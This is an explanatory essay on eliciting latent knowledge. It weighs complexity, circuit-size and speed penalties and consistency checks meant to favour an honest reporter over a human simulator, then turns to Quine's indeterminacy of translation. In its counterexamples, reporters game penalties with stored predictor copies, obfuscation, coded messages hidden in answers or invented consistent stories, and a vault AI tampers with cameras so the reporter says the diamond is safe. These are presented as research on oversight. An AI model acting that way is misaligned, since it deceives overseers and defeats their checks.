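A reporter works with a predictor, roughly, if its answers look plausible to a human given the predicted video. The second penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with, so it is in bits and can be added directly to the reporter's length. Suppose the direct translator takes 3,000,000 bits and the human simulator takes 1,000,000, so a plain complexity penalty favors the simulator. If the translator works with only one predictor, its second penalty is log₂ 1 = 0 and its total stays at 3,000,000 bits. If the simulator works with 2^2,500,000 predictors, its second penalty is 2,500,000 bits and its total is 3,500,000, so the translator now has the lower total.

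The simulator can avoid the second penalty by storing a copy of one predictor and comparing it with the predictor it is given. If the two match, it answers as a human would. Otherwise, it produces nonsense. It then works with exactly one predictor, just like the translator, and the check adds little computation. The only drawback is the length of the stored copy.

The copy may add very few bits. A predictor that simulates physics may have an enormous number of nodes that all follow the same few laws, just as every cell in the Game of Life's grid lives or dies according to one fixed rule. If the rule for generating the predictor takes 10,000 bits, the simulator with a stored copy takes 1,010,000 bits, far fewer than the translator's 3,000,000. If the predictor has no shorter description and the copy takes 2,500,000 bits, the simulator takes 3,500,000 bits, more than the translator. The penalty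 therefore works best when the predictor is complex, and Christiano and colleagues still see significant promise in it when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they consider the typical case.

A trick that takes even less storage works against one practical version of the penalty. Nobody can count all the predictors that a reporter works with, so an engineer might look for the smallest one and reward the reporter if it is large. The simulator can then store just the predictor's size. It answers normally if the predictor has at least 2,800,000 parts and produces nonsense otherwise. Storing this number takes about 22 bits, plus a short routine for measuring size, and earns the same reward as storing the whole predictor. The simulator still works with a vast number of predictors of that size, so a true count would hardly change.

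### The circuit distillation prior

The circuit distillation prior is meant to fix this penalty by measuring all complexity as circuit size. A circuit needs separate gates each time it applies a rule, so a predictor with many repeated parts no longer gets a low complexity score just because one short rule generates it.

The definition uses the following symbols. M is the trained predictor, f is a reporter, and c(f) is the number of gates in the reporter's circuit. The circuit prior p gives a circuit with c gates a probability proportional to 2^−c. M′ is a predictor chosen at random from this prior. For any reporter that answers the training questions correctly and passes a check that its answers are consistent with one another,

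p\*(f) = p(f) × P(M′ = M | f answers the training questions correctly when it reads M′)

and every other reporter gets probability zero. The last factor measures how much the reporter reveals about the predictor. Someone who learns that the direct translator works with M′ has learned a lot about how M′ represents the world. Someone who learns that the human simulator works with M′ has learned little beyond the fact that M′ contains a model of a human.

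Taking −log₂ of p\* turns it into a cost. The smaller a predictor is, the more probable the circuit prior makes it, so the smallest predictor that works with f accounts for most of the probability in the condition. This gives the approximation

c\*(f) ≈ c(f) + c(M) − min c(M′)

where the minimum covers all predictors that f works with. Every reporter has the same c(M), so it makes no difference to the ranking. What matters is the reporter's own size minus the size of the smallest predictor it can work with.

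Write f+ for the direct translator and f− for the human simulator. The translator does almost none of the work of finding the answers, so they must already be in the predictor, in the form that M uses. The smallest predictor it can work with is therefore M itself. The simulator gets the camera footage separately and needs only the human model inside M. Call that part H, and call the rest of the predictor M−H, so that c(M) = c(H) + c(M−H). The translator has the lower cost if

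c(f+) − c(M) < c(f−) − c(H)

which is the same as

c(f+) < c(f−) + c(M−H)

A plain circuit-size penalty would require c(f+) < c(f−). The new prior gives the translator an allowance equal to the size of everything in the predictor except its human model.

| Quantity | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in the reporter | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Smallest predictor it works with | 2,800,000 | 300,000 |
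| Difference | 200,000 | 700,000 |

Here M−H has 2,500,000 gates, and the translator wins although it is three times as large as the simulator. The translator would keep winning up to 3,500,000 gates. With 4,000,000 gates, its difference would be 1,200,000 and the simulator would win.

In this example, the relaxed condition allows the translator up to 700,000 more gates than the predictor. The dispute about whether a translator can be larger than its predictor matters much more here than for the plain complexity penalty. The relaxed condition will often hold if the translator never exceeds the predictor by much, but it fails if translation can take many times more gates than prediction.

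The prior also removes the benefit of storing a copy. To check one gate of the predictor against a stored copy, the simulator needs about one gate of its own, and the check makes the smallest predictor it can work with one gate larger. These two changes cancel, but the machinery that produces nonsense when a check fails still adds to the simulator's complexity. Storing only the predictor's size doesn't help either, because M is one of roughly 2^c(M) possible circuits of that size, so it remains about as hard to pick out as before. The approximate formula doesn't account for this and counts the size check as a full benefit. To use the formula safely, an engineer would have to pad smaller predictors with random gates to hide their true size from the reporter.

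A more efficient test could still defeat the prior. The simulator might examine the results of a few computations in the predictor, chosen so that only M could produce them, without looking at most of the gates. If this test has c(T) gates, and c(T) is less than c(M−H), the translator's allowance shrinks to c(T):

c(f+) < c(f−) + c(T)

In the example, a test of 800,000 gates lowers the limit from 3,500,000 to 1,800,000 gates, and the translator with 3,000,000 gates loses.

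Such a test would need fewer gates than the part of the predictor it identifies, but a longer description. If its description were shorter, "the smallest circuit that passes this test" would describe that part more briefly, which contradicts the assumption that training found the simplest predictor that fits the data. This makes the test unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The argument is weaker for real networks, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the simplest predictor.

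The allowance may also shrink when the translator is smaller than the predictor. A fake predictor could then compute a human's answer and encode it in the nodes that the translator reads. If the translator had 1,200,000 gates and encoding the answer took about as many, the fake would need 1,200,000 + 1,000,000 + 300,000 = 2,500,000 gates, fewer than the 2,800,000 in M. The allowance would fall from 2,500,000 gates to 2,200,000, but a translator this small would still win by a wide margin.

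The circuit distillation prior ranks reporters but is not yet a training method, because no one can search every smaller predictor to find the minimum. Engineers might instead use distillation, as the name suggests, which means training a smaller network to do the work of a larger one. Here they would try to shrink the predictor while keeping the reporter's answers correct. If they found no small replacement, however, the cause might be a weak search rather than a reporter that depends on M.

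### Comparing reporters as the predictor grows

Two entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed extending the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors to reporters that would do so after a small change. This would catch a human simulator whose check is easy to remove. The Alignment Research Center answers that the simulator could be obfuscated, so that it behaves the same but nobody can easily separate its parts. Adapting the obfuscated version would then be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. If the ordinary simulator is much shorter and faster than the translator, the obfuscated one can be as well.

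In another group of entries, engineers train a series of gradually more powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalize only the difference between one reporter and the next. The first predictor is simple enough that direct translation may be the shortest way to answer questions. After that, updating the translator may always be a smaller change than replacing it with a simulator.

With 100 predictors and an update of 30,000 bits at each step, the final translator takes about 3,000,000 bits. A penalty on total length would favour a simulator that takes 1,000,000 bits. But at each step, updating the translator takes only 30,000 bits, while switching to the simulator takes close to 1,000,000, so the translator is kept. The Alignment Research Center compares the idea to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will remain honest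 because staying honest takes only small updates.

The method fails if the predictor acquires a completely new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor might at first track individual cells and later also track gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. It could begin by giving its glider-based predictions very little weight, so that its forecasts change smoothly, but the translator would need a whole new set of translations as soon as the predictor started tracking gliders. If these take 1,500,000 bits and a simulator takes 1,000,000, the penalty favours adding the simulator for the glider-based predictions. The result may be a reporter that translates some facts and simulates a human on others, depending on how the predictor happens to represent them.

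The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a different approach that doesn't rank reporters by length. Researchers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce that appearance. They then check whether the same explanation applies in a new case. If the predictor forecasts an image of a diamond because a thief will install a fake, the image has a different cause inside the predictor, and the method should flag it. Because the explanation is specific to one predictor, the argument against blind penalties doesn't apply. Researchers also don't have to write down a full translation of the predictor's concepts.

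This approach shifts the difficulty to finding explanations. When the Alignment Research Center described it, it had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for the relevant behaviour would be impossible. It also proposed small test problems, including a grid in which a robot tries to stop a robber from pushing a diamond over the edge. It expected ordinary training to solve these because it saw very little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator. It thought that solving them by anomaly detection would be harder, and that a method that did so would probably extend to more difficult cases. Success on the grid would not show what happens when the human simulator is the shorter reporter.

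## Penalizing slow reporters

A direct translator can need a longer description than a human simulator, whose description length does not grow with the predictor, but still run faster. The simulator has to do inference in the whole human Bayes net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter for the computation it performs, or capping that computation.

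### Reusing the predictor's inference

Running a Bayes net forwards takes little computation. A program starts at the top and picks a value for each node given the nodes that feed into it. Working backwards from a video to its hidden causes is much harder, because the program has to find the explanations that fit the video. The most direct method computes the probability of every possible world. With 20 hidden yes-or-no variables there are 2^20 worlds, about a million, and with 40 there are about a trillion. A realistic reasoner uses an approximate method that gives up some accuracy to save time.

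The predictor has already done inference in its own net to forecast the video. A speed penalty counts only the reporter's computation, so the translator can use the predictor's inference without being penalized for it. The simulator takes the predicted video and runs inference from scratch in the human's net.

The first objection is that the translator's work may grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10^13 nodes, where almost any question might require the translator to look at many of them. If the translator reads 1% of the nodes and performs one operation on each, it needs 10^11 operations per question. A simulator that always needs 10^9 operations would be 100 times faster, so the penalty would select it.

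They make the same point with the Game of Life. The people see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The predictor tracks every cell. To check whether an object is at some location, the translator must compare every cell in the object's pattern, so its running time is proportional to the size of the pattern. The simulator only compares the block totals with each object's usual behavior. If people see larger objects more coarsely, the simulator's running time grows more slowly than the number of cells, so the translator is slower for large enough objects.

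But the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation only if it can finish its inference. Exact inference in a realistic model of the world is infeasible, so even a simulator that does the best inference it can will always make some mistakes, and more computation would remove some of them. Suppose the simulator gets 5% of the training questions wrong with 10^9 operations, and needs 10^13 to become as accurate as the translator is with 10^11. If the penalty is light enough, the translator scores better than both versions of the simulator, because the fast one makes more errors and the accurate one takes 100 times as many operations. A larger computing budget doesn't remove the translator's advantage, since the simulator can always use the extra time for better inference while the translator continues to reuse the predictor's inference.

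Reuse also shortens the translator's description, but by at most the length of the human model and the inference method. It saves the time the simulator would have spent on inference, which can keep growing as computers improve.

This saving matters only if the penalty weights running time heavily. Levin's sum adds the logarithm of the running time to the description length, so a translator that runs a thousand times faster offsets only about 10 bits of extra description.

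### Training questions that are too easy

The reply assumes that the training questions require hard inference, but Christiano and colleagues base their counterexample on the possibility that these questions don't. If the simulator can answer every training question perfectly with 10^9 operations, more computation can't improve its training performance. Its running time is then constant again, so the translator is slower than the simulator when the predictor is large enough.

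The world contains inference problems of almost unlimited difficulty. An encrypted message is an extreme case, because recovering the original text without the key takes a prohibitive amount of computation. But adding encrypted messages to the training set wouldn't help, because the predictor can't decrypt them either. The translator would have no decrypted text to look up, and both reporters would fail.

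A useful training question must be hard to answer from the video, its answer must already be computed inside the predictor, and people must know that answer. These requirements conflict because if people worked out the answer by watching the video, a simulator can probably do the same with similar effort. People and their AI assistants could get around this by spending far more effort on each training label than a reporter could spend on each answer. Another option is to take labels from whoever staged the scene. Christiano and colleagues would try inputs that are as demanding as possible for a bad reporter but easy for one that has access to what really happened, though they admit they have no good recipe for producing such inputs.

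Hard questions might still not be enough, because direct translation also has to be the most efficient way to save time, and a simulator could have easier ways to speed up. For example, it might learn to skip most of its inference whenever nobody enters the room.

### Penalizing downstream variables

The speed penalty doesn't count the predictor's work in producing the variables that the reporter reads. Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing the reporter for that work as well. The predictor computes the predicted video last, so the video is furthest "downstream". The human simulator needs this video, while the direct translator can read variables further upstream, such as those that represent the diamond itself.

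The new penalty adds up all the computation needed to produce the variables a reporter reads. It must also include the reporter's own computation, because otherwise a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat all of the predictor's work without any penalty. One way to implement both parts of the penalty is to give the reporter only the inputs and the random numbers that the predictor uses when it generates a possible future. The reporter then has to recompute anything else it uses, so an ordinary speed penalty is larger for late variables than for early ones.

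Suppose the predictor simulates a ten-minute scene in order, using 10^12 operations for each minute. A thief puts up a fake screen in minute 1 and takes the diamond in minute 2. In minute 9 the screen rips, and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The direct translator can answer "no" after minute 2. The human simulator has to wait until minute 9 to find out whether a viewer will notice the theft, so it uses more than four times as much of the predictor's computation.

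A thief reverses this advantage if he tampers with the camera before trying to take the diamond. In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, he makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and he will steal the real one only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has tampered with the camera, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether he will take it.

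| Scene | When the truth is settled | When the viewer's belief is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Theft in minute 2, screen rips in minute 9 | minute 2 | minute 9 |
| Tampering in minute 1, theft in minute 5 | minute 5 | minute 1 |

A reporter can save time by following the predictor's computation from the beginning and answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be in the room or that a human will believe it is. The argument can come from a rough simulation that is only sometimes conclusive. If a search for such an argument takes 10^10 operations and succeeds one time in 20, and each success saves nine minutes of simulation, the average saving per search is 4.5 × 10^11 operations, or 45 times the number the search takes.

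Accurate labels don't necessarily rule this reporter out. Suppose a training scene shows a thief who tampers with the camera in minute 1 and fails to open the vault in minute 5. The correct label is "yes". The translator gives that answer after five minutes of simulation and the bad reporter gives it after one, so the penalty favours the bad reporter. When a thief in a later scene succeeds, the bad reporter will still answer "yes" after the first minute, and it will be wrong.

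The vault's AI system could also cause this failure without an unusually clever thief. It searches for actions whose results seem good, so it could choose this kind of tampering because the reporter would then report that the diamond is safe.

Several entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest limited what the reporter reads in other ways. Some penalized it for the number of variables it uses. If the reporter can choose these variables as it runs, the same counterexample applies, since a few variables may be enough to determine what people will believe but not what is true. Fixing the variables in advance prevents this, but a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences in an internal language, where a fact's position depends on when the predictor added it. A translator restricted to fixed positions would often miss the fact it needs. Other entries gave each reporter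 a random subset of the variables, so that some subsets might allow translation but not simulation. If the simulator needs far fewer variables than the translator, almost every subset that is sufficient for the translator is also sufficient for the simulator.

### Checking answers against one another

A human simulator handles each scene separately and gives whatever answer would convince a person who saw only that scene. Christiano and colleagues suggest making this strategy harder by comparing the reporter's answers across many scenes. Two scenes might have nearly identical actions and videos, with tampering that is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only where it is obvious is probably simulating a human.

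One prize-winning entry turned this into a general rule that answers should change little when the world changes little. Suppose a thief raises a screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. Between the ninth and tenth attempts, the translator's answers barely change, but the simulator's answer about the diamond switches from "no" to "yes". The rule requires measuring how much the world has changed, which is difficult. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but can reverse the meaning, so an honest translator's answers would have to jump as well.

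Other inconsistencies appear only in statistics. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, which happens 1% of the time. Some of the vault's action plans have a harmless-looking property X, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location. These repeated accesses can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera feed. The predictor models this mechanism and assigns tampering a 49% chance when X is present. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they put the chance of tampering at 1%.

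The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe in about 50% of the scenes with X. When the video shows a diamond, the simulator imitates human reasoning, which treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations, so it assigns half of the 50% to each.

| In scenes with property X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
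| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both at once | about 0.5% | less than 1% |
| Both at once, if they were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

The simulator reports both events together much less often than chance, because either one is enough to explain the video. This negative correlation comes from human inference, not from the vault. Engineers could estimate the correlation by questioning the reporter about many scenes with X, and then penalize it. In a real vault the two events might also be somewhat negatively correlated, for instance if the system only has the resources for one of them, but the simulator would still show a stronger negative correlation than the translator.

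To pass such checks, a bad reporter has to make its answers consistent with those it would give in other scenes, possibly without information about which scenes the engineers will choose. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers, programs that try to convince a weaker program of some claim. A single prover can compute the most convincing answer, but two provers that can't communicate must give consistent answers without access to each other's questions, which they generally can't do for a false claim even with exponential time. If the same were true of reporters, answering honestly might take the least computation of any way to stay consistent.

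Christiano and colleagues nevertheless suspect that a bad reporter can always find a way to pass. If consistency alone could identify the truth, nobody would need a further preference, such as one for simple theories, to choose between consistent stories. A reporter might answer as a person would wherever people can judge the answer, and base its other answers on a simple, self-consistent invented world.

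For the correlation check, they sketch a more specific method in which the bad reporter starts with the simulator's answers, looks for pairs of events that will show a suspicious correlation, and shifts its answers in the opposite direction without changing what the answers imply about the video. To choose the direction, it has to find out where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor on many scenes would show this but could take longer than direct translation.

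A medium-sized model could supply the same information with less compute. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human net of size N, an intermediate model of size 2N and a predictor of size 10^12 × N. If compute is proportional to size, the reporter can run the intermediate model a million times for 2 × 10^6 × N, which is 1/500,000 of the compute needed to run the predictor once.

Such a small model might not be good enough. It would miss any trick that only the predictor can model, so scenes with those tricks would still produce suspicious correlations. The reporter could still score well if the intermediate model caught the largest errors, because the time saved might outweigh a small penalty for the rest. Increasing the consistency penalty would penalize the remaining errors more, but it could also hurt the translator. People's expectations contain systematic mistakes, so an accurate account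 of the world will sometimes look inconsistent to them, and a reporter that adjusts its answers to match their expectations could even score better. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks far from watertight, and think some check may exist that gives direct translation a large computational advantage.

### Rewarding varied answers

Other contest entries rewarded variety instead of consistency. They favoured a reporter whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

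The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a simulator that picks its story at random, choosing each story with the probability that a person would give it. It uses the predictor's state as the random seed (the number from which a program generates random choices). Suppose a person would give a 60% chance that a guard is standing behind the door. The reporter adds up some of the predictor's internal variables and answers "yes" if the last two digits of the total are 00 to 59 and "no" if they are 60 to 99.

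These answers carry no information about where the guard is. On training questions, where people are confident, nearly all the probability falls on one answer, so the reporter still matches the labels. The random choice adds very little computation, so if the ordinary simulator is much shorter and faster than the translator, this version will be too. Adding the reward to a speed or complexity penalty therefore doesn't change which reporter scores best.

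A more demanding group of entries rewarded answers only if they helped a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal variables. The second AI would have limited computing power, so it might not be able to extract anything from answers based on a scrambled seed. But the reporter could send coded messages through the wording of its answers, or through its answers to questions that people can't judge. Such a code can carry more information than honest answers. If a fact holds in one scene out of ten, an honest yes-or-no answer carries about 0.47 bits on average, while a code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often carries 1 bit.

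Engineers can block the simplest codes by allowing only a few answers and checking that they are consistent. The reporter would then have to hide its message in details that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Engineers can easily leave out questions about the moon, but the video may also leave open whether someone has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that a reporter could always hide its message efficiently. It treated this as a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to the entries that only this counterexample could defeat.

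### How far the speed penalty gets

Christiano and colleagues considered the speed penalty more promising than the complexity penalty because they couldn't rule out a clever dataset that would give the translator a large enough advantage. They concluded that speed penalties help direct translation but don't solve the problem in the worst case.

They also suggest the less ambitious goal of making the fastest reporter contain a direct translator as one of its parts, even if the whole reporter isn't honest. The reporter that stops early, for example, may translate in some scenes and rely on its shortcut in others. If people could learn the translator and the shortcuts separately, they could keep only the translator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would force a typical bad reporter into this form. Even then, people would need the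 pieces in a usable form, and getting them might take more resources than training an ordinary reporter.

If they had to act without a solution, they would train many reporters with different penalties, including the penalty on downstream variables, and reject any action if even one reporter's answer indicated tampering. When a reporter fails, its answers are likely to match what a human would believe, so an alarming answer that no human would have given deserves more trust than reassuring answers from most of the reporters.

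Later work has extended the idea in several directions, including the circuit distillation prior, which measures computation by circuit size. *Deception I ain't got time for that* argues that a preference for fast programs may work against deceptive ones, which behave well in training to pursue other goals later, because planning a deception takes computation. That argument doesn't transfer directly to reporters, because a deceptive program has to plan in addition to doing its task, whereas a human simulator replaces the work of translation with different work, which may take less computation.

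*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a language model under several standards of oversight, tells the model which one applies, and asks at deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. It doesn't rely on penalizing computation. The Alignment Research Center had raised a concern about contest entries that similarly marked each label with the evaluator's quality. The concern was that a model may learn to imitate the process that produced the labels, and then behave badly when asked for a level of quality that this process could never have reached.

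Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't settle whether a speed penalty could work. They assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, and set aside differences in computing power. The case for the speed penalty depends on those differences, because the translator gains an advantage only when the simulator lacks the computing power to finish its inference.

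## Quine's case that simplicity in translation is only practical

Engineers who penalize long or slow reporters assume that one of the tied translations is right, and hope the penalty will select it. W. V. Quine (1908–2000) argued that for countless sentences of a foreign language, nothing makes one translation right and its rivals wrong. He thought translators should still prefer simple translations, but only because simplicity makes their work easier. He was writing about human languages, so whether his argument applies to a predictor depends on which of its premises hold for predictors.

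### Translating from scratch

Quine sets out the argument in the second chapter of *Word and Object* (1960). He imagines a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has met before, without an interpreter or dictionary. Quine calls this task radical translation. The linguist's only evidence is what reaches the speakers' senses and how they behave, including what they say.

The linguist first needs the words for "yes" and "no". Suppose people answer his questions with "Evet" or "Yok". He repeats their remarks back to them, and if they usually respond with "Evet", he takes it to mean "yes". This is a guess, and he may drop it if his later work goes badly.

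A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist tentatively translates this as "Rabbit". He asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether people assent, dissent or do neither. The stimulations that would prompt assent, together with those that would prompt dissent, make up what Quine calls the sentence's stimulus meaning. It depends on what reaches the speaker's senses, so a convincing fake rabbit counts as much as a real one. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the translation of the sentence is correct, and the linguist can test this like any other hypothesis.

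A similar method works for a few logical words. An expression means "not" if adding it to a short sentence that people accept produces one they reject, and adding it to one they reject produces one they accept. But most of what people say is not a response to what is happening around them. To translate the rest, the linguist divides the sentences he has heard into recurring pieces and guesses an English equivalent for each. Quine calls these guesses analytical hypotheses. Together they form a manual, made up of a dictionary and a grammar, that translates every possible sentence of the language into English, including the many whose translation no observation could check.

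The difficulty appears when the linguist treats "gavagai" as a word instead of a whole sentence. It might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, and pointing to one means pointing to all of them. To ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, the linguist must first decide which native expression means "is the same as". That decision is another analytical hypothesis, and he can change both hypotheses together so that they still fit the same evidence.

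| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| the linking expression | "is the same as" | "is a stage of the same animal as" |
| the question, with two pointings at one rabbit | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? | Is this rabbit stage a stage of the same animal as that one? |
| the speaker's answer | Evet | Evet |

The answer supports both manuals equally. Quine's general thesis is that two complete manuals can fit everything speakers say, and everything they would say under any stimulation, yet translate countless sentences in ways that are not even loosely equivalent. One translation of a sentence might be true and the other false, provided no stimulation would lead speakers to assent to either. Quine admits he can't produce two such manuals for a real language, because writing the second would mean translating the whole language again.

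### Words and whole sentences

Quine argued in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970) that his rabbit example shows only that the reference of a word is open. The sentence "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning whether the word stands for rabbits or for stages of rabbits. He was replying to the many readers who had taken the example to be his main argument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* also separates the claim about words from the claim about whole sentences. Quine thought a systematic substitution gives a trivial proof of the first. The substitution replaces each physical object with everything in space and time outside it, and reinterprets each predicate so that it is true of the replacement exactly when the original predicate was true of the object. The two changes cancel out, so every sentence keeps its overall significance. There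 is no such proof of the claim about whole sentences, and Quine called it a conjecture in some late works.

Quine discusses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman that comes closer to a difference between whole sentences. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in several ways. John von Neumann defined each number as the set of all smaller numbers, so 5 = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Ernst Zermelo defined each number after zero as the set containing only the number before it, so 5 = {4}. The sentence "3 is a member of 5" is true under the first definition and false under the second, although both give the same arithmetic. Quine accepts that the example is limited, because the sentence makes no sense until someone has defined numbers as sets.

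Only the claim about whole sentences would matter to the owners of the SmartVault. One reporter might refer to the diamond and another to everything outside the diamond, but with the second reporter's predicates adjusted to match, both would give the same yes-or-no answers. The direct translator and the human simulator, however, sometimes give opposite answers.

### The linguist's maxim

A linguist would translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" without hesitation. Quine explains in *Word and Object* that linguists expect conspicuous wholes to have simpler names than their parts. Given a short expression and a long one, they will translate the short one as "rabbit" and the long one as "rabbit part". He has no objection to such a rule "unless mistaken for a substantive law of speech behavior".

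His essay "Ontological Relativity" (1968) turns this habit into the maxim that a short expression probably refers to a whole, enduring object. Quine calls the maxim sensible, but says the linguist imposes it to settle something objectively indeterminate. A linguist who follows it gets a manageable translation manual, but has not discovered that the speakers think in terms of whole rabbits.

In a harder case from the 1970 paper, two incompatible physical theories, A and B, fit all possible observations, and a translator wonders which one a foreign physicist believes. Quine suggests that attributing B might allow shorter and more direct translations, with fewer special rules for particular contexts, which would give the translator a reason to choose B. If both theories need extremely roundabout translation rules, the translator might conclude that the physicist believes neither. If both need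 moderately roundabout rules at different points, neither is simpler overall, and the translator will use whichever scheme he happened to find first.

In this example, simplicity is a property of the manual, just as the conditional complexity K(f | M) is a property of the translation f. But Quine sometimes gives simplicity a factual basis. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995) quotes a later passage where Quine says it would be "bad psychology" to attribute an unduly complicated grammar to the speakers, because they must have been able to learn their language. Here the reason for expecting simplicity is a fact about people, and facts about training might similarly make simplicity evidence about a network. Bostrom argues that if psychological plausibility counts at all, then all the evidence for it should count, and he complains that Quine never says precisely which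 evidence bears on a manual's correctness.

Bostrom also shows that a translation can be useful without being correct. He imagines a program that translates German perfectly, except that it puts "It is not the case that" before every sentence. The program would be very useful because anyone could delete the extra words, even though each sentence it prints contradicts the original. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine judges communication by how smoothly people interact. If practical success is the standard, he needs a way to exclude the program without appealing to the meaning of the German sentences.

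### Why simplicity counts in physics

Quine regards simplicity in physics as more than a convenience. He thinks physicists have good reason to accept molecules because a theory that includes them is simpler than a collection of loosely connected theories about projectiles, temperature changes and capillary attraction. Because nobody can check the result from outside science, he calls scientific method "the last arbiter of truth", and a preference for simplicity is part of that method.

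Quine didn't think that the world must be simple. "On Simple Theories of a Complex World" (1963) gives four reasons why simpler hypotheses may seem more likely to pass tests, even in a complicated world. People want the world to be simple, and they notice simple patterns more easily. Sometimes an experiment can confirm the simpler of two hypotheses but can't test the other. Scientists also allow simple hypotheses a wider margin of error. For example, they may treat a measurement of 5.23 as a refinement of the prediction 5.2, but as a refutation of the prediction 5.21.

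If simplicity can guide physicists to the truth without any guarantee that nature is simple, it is unclear why it can't do the same for translators. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that translation is underdetermined only in the way every serious theory is, because each goes beyond its data and other theories will fit the same data. Physicists can still be right or wrong about electrons, and Chomsky saw no reason to treat claims about language differently. The philosopher Richard Rorty also rejected the contrast between physics and translation. He thought that a question is factual if people have a rational procedure for agreeing on an answer, and translators have such procedures too.

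Quine replies that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to the underdetermination of physics. Suppose we have chosen theory A over theory B, whether for its simplicity or another reason, and want to know what the foreign physicist believes. His observation reports match ours, but both theories fit them. We can therefore accept A ourselves and still translate him as believing either A or B. New experiments won't help, because the theories predict the same observations. Asking him won't help either, because we can translate his answer to fit either theory.

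In his published response to Chomsky, Quine makes the stronger claim that the rival manuals would remain even if the whole truth about nature were available. The example with A and B doesn't establish this, because it shows only that choosing a physical theory for ourselves doesn't settle what the foreigner believes. Something in the foreigner's brain might still settle it.

The 1970 paper addresses this possibility only briefly. Quine denies that the problem is one of hidden facts that brain science might uncover. He says we can reasonably expect a distinct physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state, but not behind every distinction that people can draw in ordinary language about the mind. This leaves open whether believing A and believing B are genuinely distinct states. Someone who thinks they are will expect a physical difference between them.

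### What "no fact of the matter" means

Quine says that there is no "fact of the matter" as to which manual is correct. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains this in terms of two kinds of equivalence:

- Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence.
- Two accounts are physically equivalent if they are compatible with the same distributions of fundamental physical states.

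Two theories of the universe might use different geometries and compensate with different accounts of how bodies shrink and stretch as they move. If no observation could distinguish the theories, they are empirically equivalent, but they are not physically equivalent because they disagree about what happens to the bodies. Quine holds that rival translation manuals are physically equivalent, meaning that a complete description of the physical world would be compatible with both.

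This test requires only that any difference in what someone believes involve some physical difference, not that belief be definable in the language of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Quine thought most statements about people's beliefs pass. He held that real beliefs are states of the nerves, and that a few statements about belief, such as some about "the essential nobility of man", correspond to no such state. He therefore had no general objection to saying that a physical system believes something.

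Read literally, the definition of physical equivalence may be too strict for Quine's purpose. It requires two manuals to be compatible with the same possible physical states, including those in which people speak differently. Both manuals might fit the speakers as they are, while only one would fit if their habits changed. Quine's arguments are about actual speakers, so they show at most that both manuals are compatible with the actual physical facts. This may be all he needs, because how people might have spoken doesn't obviously determine what they mean now.

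Quine still has to explain why no physical fact could favour one manual. Grigoriev, in *Meaning as Hypothesis*, quotes Quine's premise that the only natural facts relevant to correct translation are speech dispositions, the ways people would respond to sentences in different circumstances. Grigoriev distinguishes the conclusion that translators can't discover which manual is right from the conclusion that neither manual is uniquely right. Limiting the evidence to behaviour supports the first conclusion but is not enough to establish the second, since there may be facts that people can never discover. The doctoral dissertation *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003) similarly finds Quine's definitive arguments in his behaviourism, not his physicalism.

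George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains why Quine nevertheless moves from the first conclusion to the second. For Quine, saying that "gavagai" refers to rabbits only means that an adequate manual pairs the word with "rabbit". If two manuals pair it differently and both account for all the observable behaviour, no further fact makes one right and the other wrong. George points out that Quine largely assumes this view of reference instead of defending it. Someone who thinks that reference is a real but hidden relation between a word and an object, as real as the relation between a father and his child, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

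### Gibson's dilemma

The philosopher Roger Gibson questioned Quine's contrasting claim that physics does have a fact of the matter. He found that when two complete theories of the physical world contradict each other but imply all the same true observations, Quine sometimes says only one of them is true and sometimes says both are.

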